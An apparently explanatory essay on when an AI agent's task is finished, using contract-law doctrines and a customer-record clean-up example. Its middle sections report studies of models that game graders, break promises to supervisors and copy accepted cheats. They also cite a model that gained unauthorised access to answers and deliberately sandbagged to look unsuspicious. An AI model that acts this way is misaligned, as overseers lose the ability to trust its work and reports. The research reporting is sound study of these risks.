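Suppose the 50,000 records contained 4,000 duplicate pairs, and the AI agent has correctly merged 3,800 of them. The remaining 200 pairs are 5% of the duplicates but only 0.8% of the records, so the percentage left unfinished depends on the denominator. The table compares this with three other ways the same job might end.

| What is wrong when the AI agent stops | Records affected | Has it done enough? |
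|---|---|---|
| 200 doubtful pairs, mostly customers who rarely buy, all listed | 400 (0.8%) | Yes. The firm can move, and a clerk can settle the pairs in ten hours. |
| 200 doubtful pairs among the accounts that bring in half the firm's sales | 400 (0.8%) | Probably not. Mistakes in billing or credit limits could cost far more than the clerk's time. |
| 40 pairs of different people merged into one, with no backup | 80 (0.16%) | No. The firm may be unable to recover the lost details at any price. |
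| Every duplicate merged correctly, but in a file the new system can't read | 50,000 (100%) | No, but the agent may be able to fix it in minutes. |

The unreadable file is most like Bolton's heating. The firm wanted clean records "before we move to the new system", so a file that cannot go into the new system fails the only purpose given in the instruction. Unlike Bolton, the agent can be expected to fix the problem, and it should do so before it stops.

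The third question in section 241 barely matters here, because an AI agent has no wages to lose. The firm's own interests have to justify letting the agent stop. If it stops, the firm can use the records now and doesn't have to pay for more work of little value.

### Deliberate departures, and who decides what matters

Cardozo denied any leniency to a builder who breaks a term on purpose. The Restatement is less strict and treats bad faith as one circumstance among several. In one illustration, a builder finishes a $250,000 supermarket but, angry about an unrelated deal, refuses to build a compressor cover that another builder would build for $300. The owner still owes the remaining $40,000, less damages for the missing cover.

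It is hard to say what "wilful" means for an AI agent. One that stops with 200 unresolved pairs has in a sense chosen to leave them, but nobody would object if it tried everything it was allowed to try and then said so. Suppose the firm had told it to keep the older customer number whenever it merged two records. The agent reads this, decides that the newer number suits the new system better, and keeps that one in all 3,800 merges. The database may work perfectly. McLaughlin quoted an older case on this kind of improvement, under which a builder may not put up a more costly Corinthian column if the owner ordered a plain Doric one.

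For AI agents, Cardozo's stricter rule seems better than the Restatement's. If an agent knowingly departs from a stated term without permission, the job should count as unfinished, however small the departure. The Restatement's rule saves the supermarket's builder from losing $40,000 over $300, but an AI agent faces no such loss. The agent could also have asked about the customer numbers before the first merge.

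That still leaves the unstated terms, which are most of the terms in an open-ended task. McLaughlin's deeper objection was that substantial performance lets a builder replace what the owner asked for with what the builder thinks is good enough. Cardozo answered that builders have no general license to install whatever they consider "just as good", and that a jury decides if there is doubt. This protects an owner who ends up in court, but an AI agent usually decides to stop with no one watching, and no one may review that decision later.

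An agent acting in good faith can easily get this wrong. It might find thousands of errors in a column labelled "fax" and leave them uncorrected because it concludes that nobody sends faxes any more. But the firm's warehouse might be using that column for delivery codes. The agent couldn't discover this by reasoning about what fax numbers are for, but someone at the firm would probably see the problem at once if the agent wrote in its report, "I did not correct the fax column".

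## Finished when the principal accepts the work

The easiest way to find out whether the fax column matters is to ask the firm. Under many contracts, the work is finished when the principal accepts it. The principal has to live with the result, and people tend to find it easier to judge a finished thing than to describe it in advance. A sales manager who couldn't write a rule for merging customers might look at twenty merged records and see at once that two are wrong.

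If a client could refuse the work for any reason, a builder could finish a house and never get paid. American courts therefore ask what kind of satisfaction the contract requires.

### Taste and utility

A satisfaction clause makes payment, or some other duty, depend on someone's approval. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer, Mattei, agreed to buy Hopper's land for $57,500 to go with a shopping center he was planning next door. He had 120 days to complete the purchase, which depended on a property company finding tenants on leases "satisfactory to the purchaser". Hopper backed out before the time was up. The trial court let her, reasoning that Mattei had promised nothing because he could escape by calling any lease unsatisfactory.

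California's supreme court reversed that decision. Mattei had to judge the leases in good faith, and this limited him enough to make his promise a real one. He had to be genuinely dissatisfied with the leases, and wanting to get out of the purchase wouldn't count.

Spence sorted satisfaction clauses into two groups. If the clause concerns commercial quality or mechanical usefulness, the test is whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns taste or personal judgment, a party who is honestly dissatisfied may refuse, even unreasonably. Mattei's leases belonged in the second group because whether a lease is good depends on many things, including its length, the rent, and the tenant's finances and line of business. Under a similar test in section 228 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, courts prefer to read the clause as requiring only that a reasonable person in the principal's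 position would be satisfied, where it is practicable to determine that.

The line is not always obvious. In *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc* (1983), which Posner decided, Morin had put up aluminum walls for an extension to a General Motors factory in Indiana. The contract made the owner's decision final on "artistic effect" and on the quality of the work. General Motors rejected the siding because it didn't look uniform in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. Baystone, the main contractor, replaced the siding and refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000.

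Morin won. Posner contrasted a portrait, which has to please only the buyer, with a load of pig iron that a steel plant rejects for its appearance, and he considered a factory wall closer to the pig iron. The contract specified an unpainted finish that is seldom uniform, and there was evidence that the replacement siding had the same stripes. The "artistic effect" clause came from a general-purpose form. Posner also argued that a supplier who accepted the risk of rejection on a whim would charge more, and that General Motors was unlikely to have paid extra for that freedom when it could have ordered painted siding. He admitted that this was conjecture, and that a clear enough clause would have let General Motors refuse unreasonably.

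That argument depends on the performer having something to lose, which an AI agent doesn't. There is therefore no reason to overrule a firm's honest refusal for the agent's sake, and the firm usually pays for the extra computing its fussiness causes. But if the company that supplies the agent charges only for finished clean-ups, it is in Morin's position and would want either a reasonableness test or a higher fee.

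The difference between taste and utility still helps an AI agent decide what to ask. The agent can test whether the new system reads the file, and it can judge whether two records describe the same person, as any careful clerk could. But the firm decides whether its letters should greet a customer as Bob or Robert, so the agent should show it a few examples before changing thousands of names.

*Mattei* also suggests that a rejection should identify a defect or give a new instruction. Suppose the firm refuses the cleaned records because it has since chosen a different new system. That is a good reason to order more work, but the merges aren't defective. If the software records only "rejected", the AI agent may start undoing correct merges.

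### Asking somebody else

The person who approves the work need not be the one who pays for it. Page notes in *Satisfaction of Party Or Third Person As Condition*, part of a treatise on contracts, that a contract may make payment depend on a third party's state of mind. Building contracts often name an architect to certify that the work is done. American courts generally respect an independent architect's honest refusal, even where they would overrule an owner's refusal as unreasonable, partly because the architect doesn't keep the builder's money by refusing.

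An architect is seldom wholly independent, since the owner usually hires the architect, but a certifier brings skill that the owner may lack. The sales manager can recognise a customer but might not notice that the merged file has lost the dates when customers withdrew consent to marketing. Someone who handles data protection would check for those dates first.

### When silence counts as acceptance

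Principals are often slow to reply, and sometimes never do. Under section 2-606 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer's silence can count as acceptance, but only after the buyer has had a reasonable opportunity to inspect the goods. The buyer can also accept by telling the seller so after such an opportunity, or by treating the goods as its own.

Under section 640 of the German Civil Code, a customer must accept work that matches the contract and can't refuse it over trivial defects. Once the work is complete, the contractor may set a reasonable deadline for acceptance. The work counts as accepted unless the customer refuses it by then and names at least one defect. If the customer is a consumer, silence counts as acceptance only if the contractor warned of this in writing when asking for acceptance. Acceptance normally makes the price due, moves the risk of accidental damage to the customer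 and starts the time limit for claims over defects.

Some rules fix in advance how long the principal has to object. According to Lawbrary's text of the *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, Swiss employers have one week to report defects in work done by people at home, and work they don't complain about promptly counts as accepted.

An AI agent has no invoice waiting, but it too needs a way to close a job that nobody answers for. Until then it may still have permission to change the records, and it may go on finding things to improve. A deemed-acceptance rule for the customer records could work like this:

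1. The AI agent finishes what it can and stops changing records. The software sets the job's status to "awaiting acceptance".
2. It sends a named person at the firm a short report with the 200 doubtful pairs, a sample of merges and a list of what it didn't check.
3. The message gives a deadline, say five working days, and explains what will happen if nobody replies.
4. If the person names a defect, the job reopens for that defect.
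5. If nobody replies, the job closes and the AI agent loses its access to the database.

The deadline should start only once the message has reached someone with the authority to accept the work. An automatic reply that the manager is on holiday until the 20th is a reason to extend the deadline or try a colleague.

Under this rule, silence ends the AI agent's work but gives the agent no new powers. German law has a similar limit: a trader who supplies a consumer with goods or services the consumer never ordered has no claim to payment (translated in Glöckner's *Excerpt of the German Civil Code*, 2021). But if a customer may choose between two things the contract already covers and is late in choosing, the supplier may set a reasonable deadline, after which the supplier may choose. So an AI agent might reasonably write, "Unless I hear from you by Friday, I'll use the older customer number",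 if the firm asked for a merge and either number would do.

The agent should never use that sentence for deleting the old database, writing to 6,000 customers or spending more than its budget. It also shouldn't treat silence as permission to relax the criteria that the firm approved. These steps either can't be undone or change what the firm ordered, and an unread email is very weak evidence that the firm agrees to them.

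Asking also has drawbacks. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It counts checking in or asking clarifying questions more than a simple agentic task needs as overcautious. Anthropic also wants Claude to ask when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, and to avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm even if someone requests them. It acknowledges that its models don't always meet these aims.

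For the customer records, these aims would allow the agent to ask about customer numbers before the first merge, hand over the work at the end and stop before doing anything irreversible. They wouldn't support 3,800 requests to approve a merge. Coding products that ask before continuing take fewer out-of-scope actions, but a clerk who has clicked "approve" 600 times has probably stopped reading the requests.

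### Learning to please the judge

The main objection to acceptance as a stopping condition is that it rewards work that looks finished to the person accepting it. A builder, for example, may be tempted to do poor work on pipes that the owner can't see behind a wall. This tendency may be more ingrained in AI agents, because developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually an automated one, scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model might learn to do the task well or to work out what the grader rewards, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work.

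Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they changed that belief by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

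The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capability training run that included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, which is strong evidence that this training run made the model more sensitive to its grader. The model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference in neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.

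These results come from unreleased versions of one model on a narrow set of tasks, and the judge was a grader used in training, not a customer deciding whether to accept a job. The models often sided with the grader against users, so a reward-seeking model might ignore the firm's wishes if it thinks something else is grading it. But Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a monitor that watches a model in ordinary use, and they cite a case that comes close to deceiving an inspector. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, the model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

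Accepting work that cheats can also lead other AI agents to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When the team's shared record contained only honest work, 4% cheated, compared with 94% when it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

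Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often one would arise in ordinary work. But an AI agent working on the customer records could make a similar mistake by blanking the second address to pass the test "no two records share an email address". If a hurried clerk accepts that batch, other agents that can read the log may take blanking as the approved method.

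### A different judge and a later look

Part of the solution is for something other than the AI agent to choose what the judge sees. An agent that picks its own sample of merges can pick the obvious ones, perhaps without intending to mislead, so ordinary software should draw the sample at random. At a minute each, checking all 3,800 merges would take 63 hours, whereas checking 300 would take five. If the clerk finds no mistakes in 300, the true error rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 38 bad merges. If the clerk checks only 100 and finds no mistakes, there could be about 110 bad merges.

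An independent certifier could be another AI system. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. A certifier should therefore also keep rejected work out of the record that other agents read. If a developer trains the AI agent on the certifier's verdicts, training will reward any work the certifier approves, even if the task is unfinished, so developers should keep some checks out of training.

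Inspection can miss defects, so the law usually lets a customer complain later about those it couldn't reveal. Under the Swiss Code of Obligations, as reproduced by droit-bilingue.ch, approval releases a contractor from liability except for defects that a normal inspection could not have found or that the contractor deliberately concealed. The customer must report such a defect on becoming aware of it. American buyers of goods have a similar duty. Under section 2-607, as published by the Vermont Legislature, a buyer who has accepted goods can no longer reject them for defects discovered later, but keeps other remedies if they notify the seller within a reasonable time after they discovered, or should have discovered, the breach.

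A right to reject an AI agent's work later is of little use unless the original records and the merge log still exist, so they must not be deleted just because the job closes after five days of silence.

Suppose the firm accepts the clean-up in March, and in May a son receives his father's invoice. The clerk can find the merge in the log and restore both records. But by then the combined record has four new orders, and someone has to work out which man placed each one, which the old records don't show. The firm should check the riskiest merges, such as people who share a name and an address, before it takes the first order in the new system.

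## Finished when more effort is not worth its cost

At some point, paying a clerk to check risky merges for another hour costs more than the mistakes it would catch. The same goes for the AI agent's own work. A sixth search of the customer records might find seven more duplicates, but the firm may not want to pay for it. Courts also have to decide how much effort is enough when a contract requires someone to make an effort but doesn't say how much.

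### Promising a result and promising to try

French lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, a duty to bring about an outcome, from an obligation of means, a duty to make a proper effort towards one. A carrier who agrees to deliver a parcel owes a result and has failed if the parcel never arrives, while a doctor who agrees to treat a patient owes a proper effort and hasn't failed just because the patient stays ill.

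UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules for contracts, draws the same line. Under UNIDROIT's *Article 5.1.4 PICC* (2016), a party who owes a specific result must achieve it. A party who owes best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances. To tell which duty a party owes, UNIDROIT's *Article 5.1.5 PICC* (2016) lists four factors, among others:

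- how the contract expresses the duty
- the price and the other terms
- how much risk the result normally involves
- how far the other party can influence the performance

One task can contain both an obligation of result and an obligation of means. Converting the customer records to a format the new system can read looks like an obligation of result, because it involves little risk and is entirely under the AI agent's control. Nobody could safely promise to find every duplicate, since that depends on what the firm's staff typed over many years, so this part looks like an obligation of means. Trans-Lex, a collection of principles of international commercial law, notes that parties use "best efforts" to soften a main duty when success is uncertain at signing.

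Unlike an obligation of result, an obligation of means has no required result to mark its end, so American courts have had to work out how much effort is enough.

In *Wood v Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a fashion designer gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to market her designs and endorsements in return for half the proceeds. She then endorsed goods without telling him and kept the money. When Wood sued, she argued that there was no contract because he had never promised to do anything. New York's highest court found for Wood by four votes to three. Judge Cardozo reasoned that the designer would earn nothing from the deal unless Wood worked at it. He therefore read into the contract a promise by Wood to use reasonable efforts, but he didn't have to decide how much work that meant.

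*Bloor v Falstaff Brewing Corp* (1979) came closer to specifying an amount of effort. Falstaff bought the Ballantine beer brands in 1972, agreeing to pay the seller 50 cents a barrel for six years and to use its best efforts to keep sales high. By 1975 it reported having lost about $22 million on Ballantine, and a new controlling shareholder cut the brand's advertising from $1 million a year to $115,000. Falstaff's finances recovered, but Ballantine's sales collapsed.

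A federal appeals court held Falstaff in breach. Judge Friendly accepted that Falstaff didn't have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine, but ruled that it couldn't let Ballantine's sales plummet merely because that was best for its overall profits. Once the seller's side had shown that Falstaff didn't care about Ballantine's volume, Falstaff had to prove that anything significant it could have done would have been financially disastrous. That leaves a wide range of efforts that would be unprofitable but not ruinous.

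### When a buyer may give up on a product

Many recent cases come from Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. They often concern earnouts, the part of a purchase price that the buyer pays only if the acquired business later reaches agreed milestones. The sellers want the buyer to keep working towards them, but the buyer may come to prefer other projects.

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion and promised up to $2.35 billion more for ten milestones, eight of which were clearances from the US FDA. J&J had to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain the clearances, which the contract defined as its usual practice for "priority" devices. It could consider ten factors, including safety, competition and expected profit, but not the cost of the milestone payments.

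J&J never paid any of the $2.35 billion. Within days of the purchase, it entered Auris's main robot, iPlatform, in a 25-day contest against its own robot, Verb, and more than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to prepare. After iPlatform won, J&J decided to combine the two projects and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team, although it had forecast that combining them would cause a year's delay. By the end of 2021, it had abandoned iPlatform without submitting it for approval.

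J&J argued that the ten factors justified each of these steps. Justice LeGrow, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), disagreed. The factors let J&J choose among reasonable ways to reach the milestones, but not take steps that predictably undermined the milestones to serve other business aims. J&J had never treated Velys, its only comparable priority device, in a similar way.

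J&J did better over Monarch, Auris's other robot. A patient had died in a study of a device that Monarch needed for one milestone. J&J tried to persuade the FDA that the device didn't need another clinical trial, failed, and missed the deadline. The trial judge considered these efforts flawed but still commercially reasonable, since success would have saved time. LeGrow cited this as an example of the discretion that the ten factors actually gave. Someone who has promised effort can keep that promise by taking a reasonable approach, even if it fails.

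The court was much stricter about what counted as a result. The first iPlatform milestone, worth $400 million, required 510(k) clearance. After the sale, the FDA closed that route for the first version of iPlatform and later offered another, called De Novo. The trial judge had treated De Novo approval as equivalent. LeGrow reversed that part of the ruling because the contract named 510(k) and the parties could have foreseen the change. But J&J still owed effort towards the later milestones, even if reaching them required De Novo approval first. The trial court had awarded more than $1 billion, including damages for a separate fraud. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the sellers, puts the final judgment at about $811 million.

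In another earnout case, the contract compared the buyer with other companies. Alexion bought Syntimmune in 2018 to develop a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, paying $400 million at once and promising up to $800 million more. It had to make the efforts that similar companies typically make for similar products, although it never had to act against "prudent business judgment". No competitor was in quite the same position, so Vice Chancellor Zurn (2024), in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, asked what a hypothetical company like Alexion would have done, and reached a different answer for each of three decisions:

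- In April 2020, Alexion moved most of the drug's funding to products it could launch by 2023, a target it had announced to investors. This fell short of the promised effort because the target was peculiar to Alexion. But the sellers couldn't prove that the cut had cost them a milestone.
- Alexion stopped developing the intravenous version for one disease. This was reasonable, because delays had removed much of that version's head start over a more convenient one that went under the skin.
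- In December 2021, Alexion ended the whole program. This was a breach. Alexion pointed to the drug building up in volunteers' bodies, but none of them had suffered a serious side effect, and a typical company would have gathered more data.

Another study would have taken about six months. Zurn concluded that the pressure to stop came from AstraZeneca, which had just bought Alexion and had promised $500 million in recurring savings.

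Zurn awarded $130 million for a milestone that Alexion had already reached and, in 2025, about $181 million for the abandoned milestones. The two sides were still settling the terms of the final judgment in August 2026, according to a letter from Zurn (2026) in *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*. No appeals court had ruled on the case by then.

Buyers can win these cases. Cephalon had bought a company whose drug might treat both a form of asthma and an inflammation of the esophagus. It stopped work on the esophageal disease in 2012, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (2024). Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Opines on Meaning of Commercially Reasonable Efforts* (2024) explains that the court asked whether a reasonable actor in the same circumstances would have continued, and found no breach. The Delaware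 Supreme Court (2025) affirmed the decision.

A performer can't tell whether more work is worth its cost until somebody specifies whose costs count, and the contracts allowed the buyers to count different costs. According to Zurn, the buyer in the Cephalon case could weigh everything, including the milestone payments and the other projects it would have to give up. J&J's contract prohibited it from counting the milestone payments. Alexion could consider its own interests only to decide when further effort would become imprudent.

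### Joint gain

In *Principles of Relational Contracts* (1981), Charles Goetz and Robert Scott proposed reading "best efforts" as the level of effort that gives the two parties to a contract the largest combined gain. On this reading, work should continue as long as further effort is expected to add more value than cost, counting both parties together.

Suppose Wood could bring in one more sale of the designer's work, worth $10 before the cost of promoting it. He keeps half, so if he thinks only of himself, he won't spend more than $5 to get the sale. But he and the designer together gain from any sale that costs less than $10 to promote. On Goetz and Scott's reading, Wood must therefore pursue the sale even if promoting it costs him $7 and he loses $2. He agreed to this when he took the exclusive right, and he could have asked for a larger share in return.

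A milestone payment moves money from the buyer to the sellers without using anything up, so it doesn't reduce their combined gain. J&J's contract, which required J&J to ignore those payments, fits Goetz and Scott's theory better than Cephalon's does. The theory is harder to apply in court, because a judge rarely knows what one more sale would have cost. Under Friendly's rule in the Falstaff case, a judge avoids that calculation by asking whether the brewer had cared about sales at all and then requiring it to justify itself.

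An AI agent earns no profit of its own, and in the customer records task the firm gets all the gains and bears most of the costs. The agent should therefore follow a simpler rule and keep working while the next piece of work is worth more to the firm than it costs the firm.

### The next pass

Suppose the AI agent searches the customer records for duplicates in passes, each with a looser matching rule than the last. Every duplicate it removes saves the firm $2 in postage and staff time, and every pass costs $40 in computing and checking. The fifth column of the table adds $20 per pass for the harm the agent expects to cause by merging records of different people.

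| Pass | Duplicates found | Value | Gain after $40 cost | Gain after a further $20 of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | $6,000 | $5,960 | $5,940 |
| 2 | 900 | $1,800 | $1,760 | $1,740 |
| 3 | 270 | $540 | $500 | $480 |
| 4 | 81 | $162 | $122 | $102 |
| 5 | 24 | $48 | $8 | −$12 |
| 6 | 7 | $14 | −$26 | −$46 |

If the agent counts the expected harm, it should stop after the fourth pass instead of the fifth and leave about 30 known or suspected duplicates alone.

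The agent should judge each pass by its own return, not by the total. Six passes cost $240 and find duplicates worth $8,564, but nearly all of that value comes from the first two, and the sixth loses $26. For the same reason, the money the agent has already spent shouldn't affect whether it runs another pass.

The agent has to decide whether to make another pass before it knows what that pass will find. In this example, each pass finds about 30% as many duplicates as the one before, so after a pass that finds 24, the agent can expect about seven from the next. Real searches can be less regular. If the agent has compared only names and emails, its first comparison of phone numbers could find 500 duplicates that five earlier passes missed. One pass that finds few duplicates is a reason to stop repeating that kind of search, but the agent should consider whether it has a different kind left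 to try.

Sometimes the firm needs only the best of several options, such as one program for matching records. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagined closed boxes, each with an uncertain prize X and a cost c to open, from which the searcher finally keeps one prize. Leaving out the discount he applied for waiting, each box has a reservation value z, which solves

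c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize would exceed z, counting zero when it doesn't. A searcher who already holds a prize worth z breaks even on average by opening the box. Weitzman proved that, if the boxes are independent, the best plan is to open them in descending order of reservation value and stop once the best prize in hand is worth at least as much as the reservation value of every closed box.

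For example, an AI agent can test three matching programs before it chooses one:

- Program A costs $10 to test and has a 10% chance of saving the firm $200. Otherwise it is useless. Its reservation value is $100, because 0.1 × (200 − 100) = 10.
- Program B costs $10 to test and has a 50% chance of saving $100. Otherwise it is useless. Its reservation value is $80.
- Program C costs $5 to test and will certainly save $55. Its reservation value is $50.

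The agent should test A first, although A has the lowest average saving. It stops if A works, tests B if A fails, and tries C only if B fails too. A doubtful option can be worth testing early because the agent can rule it out with little effort and gains a lot if it works. The formula doesn't apply to the duplicates themselves, since the firm benefits from every duplicate the agent finds, not just the best one.

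### Agents that count no cost

These rules all depend on the agent treating effort as a downside. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes and counts them, but it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, and nothing else matters to it, so it counts again. It might go on to build more and more computers to become very slightly more certain.

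Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a similar example in a 2017 talk, borrowed from the Disney film *Fantasia*. A magic broom has to fill a cauldron, and it scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Even when the cauldron looks full, there is a small chance that it isn't, perhaps because of a leak. Another bucket of water slightly raises the broom's expected score and carries no penalty, so the broom keeps pouring while the workshop floods.

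Suppose a finished clean-up is worth $8,000 to the firm and each extra check halves the remaining chance that it has failed. When that chance is 2%, another check is worth 1% of $8,000, or $80. At 1% the check is worth $40, and at 0.5% it is worth $20. If a check costs $40, the agent should stop when the chance of failure reaches about 1%. If checks cost nothing, the agent never stops, because each one is still worth a little.

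Ordinary AI agents today usually stop as soon as the model replies without requesting a tool, so neither thought experiment describes them. But people can make real agents behave more like those examples. The persistence instructions that Lee and colleagues tested told agents to see the task through without setting any penalty for effort, and the agents broke more rules. Penalizing each step wouldn't fully fix this either. The broom would stop sooner if using water were penalized, but it would still ignore the flooded floor unless somebody had penalized that too.

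### Aiming for enough

An agent can also aim for a result that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing" in the 1950s. An agent removing duplicates, for example, could stop once it expects to have removed 95% of them.

Stuart Armstrong objected to this in a 2011 post, *Satisficers Want to Become Maximisers*. A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its threshold, including turning itself into a maximiser or building one, since a maximiser would probably meet the threshold easily. The title somewhat overstates the argument, because a satisficer also accepts modest plans and may find one of those first. But a threshold only sets a minimum, so it doesn't rule out extreme plans. An agent that has to remove 95% of the duplicates could meet the target by starting a program that searches all weekend and merges anything similar.

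Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes a way to limit how unusual the chosen plan can be. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a set of plans with a probability for each, such as the plans careful clerks would make. It ranks these plans by how well they should achieve the goal, takes the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random according to the original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

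This can make any plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So the expected amount of any kind of harm, even one nobody thought to measure, is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent copied a random clerk.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the clerks' plans would destroy the customer database, at a cost of $500,000. Copying a random clerk then has an expected cost of $50. With q = 0.1, the chance of disaster is at most one in 1,000 and the expected cost is at most $500. With q = 0.01, these limits rise to one in 100 and $5,000. If the disastrous plan scores best, perhaps because an empty database contains no duplicates, a maximiser always chooses it, and the expected cost is the full $500,000.

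The bound is only as good as the base distribution, and it weakens if the agent makes many choices this way. Two successive choices at q = 0.1 can make a bad combination 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. A quantilizer also doesn't find the point where more work stops being worthwhile. If clerks make between two and eight passes and the score is the number of duplicates found, the top tenth will be mostly eight-pass plans, though the agent won't make 8,000 passes because no clerk would.

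*Non-maximizing Policies that Fulfill Multi-criterion Aspirations in Expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and Oliver, 2024) describes an agent that doesn't maximise anything. The agent is given an "aspiration set", a range of acceptable totals for one or more measures. For the customer records, this could be 4,100 to 4,300 merges at a cost of $150 to $250. The agent works out which expected totals it can still reach from each situation and chooses actions, at random if necessary, that keep its expected totals within the range. After each action, it updates the aspiration set for the rest of the task. Unlike a satisficer's threshold, the range has an upper limit, so 8,000 merges would be a failure.

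Many plans can satisfy the same aspiration, so a designer can choose among them based on safety. That choice matters because the guarantee covers only averages, and a plan that makes 8,400 merges half the time and none the other half also averages 4,200. The target can also be wrong. If the database contains only 3,000 duplicates, an agent that aims for 4,200 merges has to merge 1,200 pairs of records that belong to different people. The firm should instead set a range for something it can measure without knowing the total number of duplicates, such as the share of duplicates left in a random sample.

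### Whether language models stop at a target

Language models don't calculate an optimal plan from an explicit goal, so whether they overshoot has to be determined by experiment. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested this in *BioBlue* (2025). In some simulations, a model had to keep a quantity near a target, as an animal regulates its body temperature or food intake, and too much was as bad as too little. In others, it had to balance several goals with diminishing returns, where one more unit of a neglected goal was worth more than one more of a plentiful one.

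The models often started well, but then began to push a quantity up without limit, or pursued one goal and neglected the others, and they seldom recovered. Some runs succeeded to the end, so the models could evidently understand the task. The researchers compared the failures to runaway maximisers because the errors tended towards maximising and weren't just random confusion.

This is limited evidence about current AI agents, because the simulations were bare number games and the models were small commercial ones, now far behind the best. The timing of the failures is more worrying than their frequency, because a short test would have missed them and people leave agents alone mostly on long tasks.

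In a newer experiment with more realistic work, Chen and colleagues tested agents in broken software environments. Many agents kept going when another step was worth almost nothing, but far fewer did so once they could hand the problem to a human. They apparently kept going more because they lacked an easy way to stop than because they lacked better information.

### Guessing the numbers

One objection to the cost rule is that the AI agent must guess what a duplicate is worth ($2 in the example), how many duplicates the next pass will find, and how much harm a bad merge would do. An agent inclined to stop or continue could choose guesses that justify doing so.

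Courts have the same difficulty. In the Alexion case, the company and experts on both sides estimated the drug's chance of approval, but Zurn gave those estimates no weight in deciding whether Alexion had breached. The judge could decide without them because other evidence showed that little had changed between June 2021, when Alexion was expanding the program, and December, when it ended it. To set damages, however, Zurn had to use probabilities, and weighted each milestone payment by its probability of success. LeGrow likewise upheld damages based on probabilities that the parties had estimated before the Auris sale. Those estimates were at least made when neither side was arguing about who was to blame.

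A firm that uses an AI agent can apply the same safeguard by deciding what finding a duplicate is worth before the work starts. Ordinary software can record the cost of each pass and the number of duplicates it found, so the agent has less to guess. If the agent can't predict what the next pass will find, it can test the looser matching rule on 1,000 records before running it on all of them. Zurn faulted Alexion for ending its program when a typical company would have gathered more data, and the agent's test would take minutes instead of six months.

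Moderate errors in valuing a duplicate also matter less than the objection implies. Harm aside, the agent should stop after the fifth pass if a duplicate is worth between $1.67 and $5.71. If the true value is $1, the fifth pass wastes $16. If it is $10, stopping after the fifth pass forgoes a gain of $30 from the sixth. Both amounts are small compared with the thousands of dollars that the early passes save. Near the right stopping point, the next pass is worth about what it costs, so running it makes little difference.

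Rare, serious harm is harder to estimate. The $20 of expected harm per pass could be a one-in-1,000 chance of a $20,000 claim from a customer whose details went to a stranger. If the real chance is one in 100, the expected harm is $200 and the agent should stop after the third pass. The agent can't tell which figure is right from four passes without a complaint. Backups and spot checks reduce the loss itself, and the firm can also forbid a fifth pass regardless of the agent's estimate.

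## Finished when the authority to act ends

If the firm forbids a fifth pass, the AI agent must stop after the fourth, even if another pass would be worthwhile, because it no longer has permission to continue. On this view, an agent should ask whether it may still act before it asks whether the work is good enough. If it may not act, it should stop, whatever state the work is in.

The law on legal agents treats a task as finished when the authority to act ends. A legal agent's actual authority comes from what the principal said or did, as the legal agent reasonably understands it. A broker has no right to sell a house after that authority ends, even at an excellent price. An AI agent has no authority in this legal sense, but the rules for ending authority translate quite easily into rules for ending a run.

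### How a legal agent's authority ends

Sections 105 to 108 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958) cover four ways an agent's authority can end. Suppose a landowner asks a broker to sell a field for $50,000 by 30 June, unless her son decides to farm it.

- **Time passes.** The broker's authority ends on 30 June. If the owner had given no date, it would end after a reasonable time.
- **Somebody completes the act.** The authority ends when the field is sold, even if another broker sold it.
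- **A stated event occurs.** The authority ends if the son decides to farm the field.
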